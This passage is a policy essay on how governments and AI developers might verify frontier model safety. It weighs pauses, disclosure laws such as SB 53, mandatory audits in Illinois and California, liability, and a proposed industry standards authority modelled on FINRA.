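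A general objection to slowing down is that it restrains only those who comply. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds every major developer. It is also convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI.

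### Paying for research and time

If the science is immature, governments should fund it and give evaluators enough time to use it. Governments also need evidence to work from. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Before deploying a frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to collect evidence for later policies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

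Disclosures are useful evidence only if they are accurate. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that without outside verification, the state may catch only fairly egregious violations. It cites the tobacco industry, which misled the public about evidence it already had.

The US government has mostly sought access to models and time to test them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. That is enough time for automated tests and some expert red teaming, but not for a study like the biology trial, whose laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. The government has also kept the details of its assessments private, as MLex reports, so other scientists can't learn from them or judge their quality.

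"Voluntary" may also be the wrong word for this arrangement. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare notes that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. The analysis calls this a licensing system in practice. A licensing system with unpublished standards has no preset burden of proof, so a developer can't know what evidence it needs to provide, and the public can't know what a licence means.

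A broader problem with waiting for better science is that developers can keep releasing models in the meantime, and can cite the field's immaturity each time someone asks for a binding threshold. Research is probably worth funding whichever explanation is right, but that doesn't settle what to do about a model that will be ready next month.

### Mandates, payment and liability

If developers could verify much more than they do, the remedy is to make them do it. Lawmakers can require outside audits, change who pays for the audits, force developers to disclose results, or make developers pay for the harm they cause.

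In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An auditor checks each year whether the company has followed the law and its own published safety framework, and the company publishes a summary. The auditor can see any material it reasonably needs. But the company hires the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform there. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would be closer to the reformed system in Gujarat, which worked.

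In September, by contrast, California's governor signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until January 2029 to set up the register, after which unregistered people can't carry out the audits it covers. At METR's current doubling time, models' time horizons would grow more than 100-fold by then.

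The most serious worry about mandatory audits is that a customer who sees that a model's developer has passed an independent audit may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that someone has established that the model is safe. Both California laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can check those, but a company could pass by faithfully following a poor safety framework.

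The June draft of SB 813 went further and called for the best-qualified auditors to be capable of verifying that a system "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk. No evaluator can currently do that for a frontier model. Business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". They have an interest in delay, but they are right that a legal duty to audit doesn't create a method for doing it.

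This argument supports limiting what auditors say more than it supports abolishing audits. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR gave separate ratings for the reasoning, the information supplied and its own agreement, and it marked one claim "uncertain". Under Anthropic's proposal for federal rules, evaluators would publish reviews of this kind. A regulator could require the same format, with the weakest assumption on the first page, and forbid companies from advertising the result as a certificate of safety.

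An audit also changes little if the company can ignore it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies have to fix the faults it finds. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits nationwide and override some state laws, but Congress hasn't advanced it.

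Liability would give developers a reason to fix faults without an order from a regulator. It works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough for the company to pay for, and even then a victim may struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would combine several of these remedies. According to Constantin (2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*), the United States would lead the body, which would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. He based the proposal on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

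The version now planned is weaker. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies want to launch the authority by early 2027 without government oversight. They first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that the planners haven't decided whether the authority should test models itself, and that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be included in the first round of assessments.

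Shared standards would still be valuable. They could set how long outside testing lasts and what details a report must include, and no developer would lose ground to the others by complying. The companies also know more about their models than any legislature does. But they would be writing the standards by which others judge them, and some people in the industry fear that the companies will use those standards to keep smaller rivals out.

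The comparison with FINRA also omits what makes it effective. American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. The AI companies haven't said what their authority could do to a member that released a model against its advice.
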